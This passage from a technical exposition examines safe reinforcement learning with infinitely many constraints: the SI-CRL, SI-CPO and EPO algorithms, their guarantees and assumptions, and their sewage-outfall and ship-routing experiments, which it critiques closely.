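Optimism makes more sense for agents that learn while they act. Such an agent tries the action that it overrates, records what happens and corrects its estimate. SI-CRL borrows the technique from this setting but plans once, from a fixed dataset, so it cannot correct its mistakes. In SI-CRL, optimism keeps the program linear and ensures that it has a solution. The guarantee is correspondingly limited to violations of at most ε, given enough data.

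A pessimistic planner would require every limit to hold under every model in the confidence set. Substituting z no longer works, because each cost function can have its own worst model. The confidence set is sa-rectangular because the intervals for different state-action pairs are independent. Deciding whether a stationary policy meets many limits over such sets is NP-hard in general.

There are two cheaper ways to add some pessimism. One is to lower every limit by the largest error that the dynamics can cause. If each pair has at most two possible next states, Zhang and colleagues show that a policy's true and planned costs differ by at most

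> 12 √(log(4/δ) / (n(1 − γ)³)),

where n is the number of recorded moves from each pair. If SI-CRL plans with limits lowered by this amount, its policy meets the original limits with high probability, apart from the loop's own tolerance. The price is a large dataset. With 8 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, an allowance of 0.5 on a total cost that can reach 10 requires about 6.1 million moves from every pair, or 196 million in all. Some policy must also stay below every limit by that allowance.

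The other way is to audit the finished policy. Dynamic programming can find a fixed policy's highest cost under a given c_y over the confidence set, and the designer can repeat this for many values of y. This is tractable because it evaluates a policy instead of searching for one. A policy that fails the audit may still be safe under the true dynamics, but the designer has no evidence that it is.

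### Training a policy without a transition model

SI-CRL cannot handle continuous states, such as a ship's position. For such problems, Zhang and colleagues added a second algorithm in 2023. SI-CPO adjusts the parameters θ of a policy, for example the weights of a neural network, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy many times and estimate its total cost under the functions c_y. The same runs serve every y.
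2. Search for the y with the largest estimated excess over its limit.
3. If the excess is at most η, mark the policy as good and change θ slightly to raise the reward. Otherwise, change θ slightly to lower the cost under that y.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns one of the good policies at random. Unlike the cutting-plane loop, it does not keep a list of cost functions. It responds to one violated limit at a time and may violate an earlier limit again.

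The analysis covers a version that uses natural policy gradients, which scale each step by how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. With high probability, the good policies satisfy

> average shortfall from the best safe reward ≤ ε + b
>
> violation of any limit by any good policy ≤ 2ε + b

The number of rounds grows as 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶) and the number of interactions with the environment as 1/(ε⁴(1 − γ)¹⁰). The bound on interactions applies when the approximation error described below is of the same order as ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bounds are about 100 million rounds and 100 trillion interactions, before constants and logarithms. The reward guarantee is an average, but the safety guarantee covers every good policy, so drawing one at random does not weaken it.

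The term b comes from the limits of the policy class. Let ε_bias be the mean squared error with which the class can represent how much better each action is than the policy's average action. Then

> b = √(κ · ε_bias / (1 − γ)³),

where κ measures how unevenly the optimal policy visits the state-action pairs. For 8 states and 4 actions, κ can be as large as 32. With γ = 0.9, an ε_bias of only 0.0001 can then add 1.8 to the violation bound, on a total cost of at most 10. More data and more rounds do not reduce this term.

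The proof also requires the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix to stay above a fixed positive number, which means that every change of parameters must change the policy at some minimum rate. A softmax policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)), does not meet this condition, because adding the same number to all the parameters of one state leaves the policy unchanged. The paper uses a softmax policy in its sewage test and states that this policy satisfies the assumptions. Fixing one parameter in each state would remove these zero eigenvalues, but the remaining eigenvalues would still approach zero as the policy became deterministic.

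### Sewage outfalls

Zhang and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated region with eight sewage outfalls, of which one is active at a time. The agent can switch to another outfall, which incurs a penalty, and must keep the accumulated pollution under a limit at every point of a unit square. An outfall at position s adds 1/(1 + ‖y − s‖²) to the pollution at y. A policy that picks its actions uniformly at random meets the limits by a margin of only one part in a million.

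The experiments compared SI-CRL with naive discretisation. When each method used nine cost functions, SI-CRL's policy violated the constraints far less. Across 100 random seeds, SI-CRL also took less time to reach a given accuracy, even though it solved a series of linear programs and discretisation solved only one. SI-CRL needed far fewer cost functions, and the solver could start each program from the previous solution.

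The comparison at nine cost functions shows that choosing them well helps, but SI-CRL searched a grid of 100,000 points for the worst violation in every round, while the baseline considered only its nine. Checking a point takes little computation when the dynamics have been estimated and there are only eight states. It would take much more if each check needed new simulations.

In the test, SI-CPO checked 100 new random locations each round. The baselines used fixed grids and CRPO, an existing algorithm that alternates between reward and cost steps as SI-CPO does. Averaged over 20 seeds, SI-CPO reached a low error in fewer rounds than any baseline, and its rounds were shorter.

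| Method | Seconds per round, sewage | Seconds per round, ship |
|---|---|---|
| SI-CPO (neural version for the ship) | 0.19 | 11.39 |
| Fixed grid, 250 points | 0.23 | 8.91 |
| Fixed grid, 500 points | 0.30 | 10.05 |
| Fixed grid, 1,000 points | 0.45 | 11.78 |

Surprisingly, 100 random points beat a fixed grid of 1,000. A regular grid that size has a spacing of about 0.03, and the pollution formula varies little over that distance, so the locations the grid misses are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that random search may exploit structure in the problem and that drawing new points each time avoids the bias of a fixed grid.

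### A ship and a protected site

The ship has to sail from one corner of a unit square to the opposite one, with an ecologically sensitive site in the middle. At each step it moves 0.1 and adds e^(−20r) to the pollution at distance r from the ship. The pollution limit is 0.02 at the site and rises steeply with distance from the site. On the direct route, total pollution at the site would reach about 1.18, nearly 60 times the limit, so the ship has to go around.

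This test used a neural version of SI-CPO, with two hidden layers of 512 units and PPO for the policy steps. SI-CPO found a short route that met the limits. The baseline with a grid of 1,000 points did not find a feasible route, and its reward and violations oscillated during training. Adding grid points did not help. The results are averages over 20 seeds.

The guarantee for SI-CPO does not cover this test. The ship's rewards and costs are undiscounted, so γ = 1 and the bounds are infinite. The neural version also returns the policy from the final round instead of drawing one from the good set, and the algorithm does not ensure that this policy is good. The experiment is evidence that focusing on the worst location helps training, but a designer would still have to check the returned route.

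### When the policy class is not convex

Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their occupancy measures, so the set of safe weights is generally not convex. A solver can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. The master value is then no longer an upper bound on the best safe reward. Failing to find a policy that meets the listed limits also does not prove that none exists.

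The packing argument for SI-CRL still holds because it does not use convexity. It needs only costs that change gradually with y and a solver that meets all the listed limits in each round. The loop therefore still stops, and if its search for violations is reliable, the final policy exceeds no limit by more than η. This is true even if the solver gets stuck at a policy with lower reward.

A separate research group, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), adapted the loop for neural policies in *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They criticise SI-CPO because its guarantees are only probabilistic and averaged, and report that it often broke the limits in their tests. The criticism about averaging is too strong, since SI-CPO's violation bound covers each good policy. But that bound permits small violations, so their test results do not contradict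 it.

The EPO algorithm keeps a short list of cost functions. In each round it adds one whose limit the current policy exceeds by more than η, retrains the policy with any method that handles finitely many limits, and then deletes the cost functions whose Lagrange multipliers are zero. Deletion keeps the retraining problem small, but it could let the algorithm return to a policy it had already rejected. The termination proof rules this out in three steps.

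1. Retraining removes a violation of more than η. If costs change by at most L per unit of distance in θ, the parameters must have moved by more than η/L.
2. The proof assumes that the Lagrangian, which here is the negative reward plus the weighted excess costs, curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. The move then lowers the reward by more than μη²/(2L²).
3. The reward starts at J_max or less, where J_max is the best reward without limits, and it never falls below J*, the best safe reward. The number of rounds is therefore at most

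> 2L²(J_max − J*) / (μη²).

This bound does not depend on the dimension of y, whereas the bound for SI-CRL grows exponentially with it. However, each retrained policy must be both optimal for its list of limits and close to the previous policy, which is a demanding pair of assumptions. The paper justifies the closeness assumption by noting that algorithms such as PPO take small steps, but a small step may not reach the new optimum. In the corridor example, a single cut moved the optimal share of corridor 2 from two thirds to zero.

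The curvature assumption also excludes some common cases. If the unknowns are occupancy measures, the Lagrangian is linear and has no curvature. If a neural network ends in a softmax layer with a separate offset for each action, raising all the offsets equally leaves the policy unchanged, so the Lagrangian is flat in that direction. Zhang and colleagues mention that EPO does not need the assumption if it never deletes a cost function, though its list of cost functions may then grow very long.

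### When the search misses a violation

As in the basic loop, EPO can continue once it finds any violation above η, but it can stop safely only if none exists in Y. In practice, it checks successively finer grids and runs a local search from points near the limit. This search can miss a narrow violation between grid points, and the theorem that bounds the final violation by η assumes this doesn't happen. The theorem also assumes the policy's costs are known exactly, but the implementation estimates them from sampled runs.

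Random search has the same weakness. If a policy breaks its limit on 1% of a region, 100 random points all miss that part with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Later rounds would probably detect and correct the problem, but a policy that the algorithm marked as good before then stays in the set from which SI-CPO draws its answer.

A designer who knows how quickly the costs change with y can allow for missed violations. On a regular grid with spacing h, every point of Y is within h/2 of a grid point in each coordinate, so the worst excess is at most the largest excess on the grid plus βh/2. With β = 20, as in the earlier example, and 100,000 grid points on a unit square, the allowance is about 0.03 on the total cost. The designer can lower every limit by this amount, plus the tolerance and an allowance for sampling error. Matching this precision takes about 32 million grid points with three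 parameters and 10 billion with four. The check is therefore practical only when the uncertainty has a few parameters.
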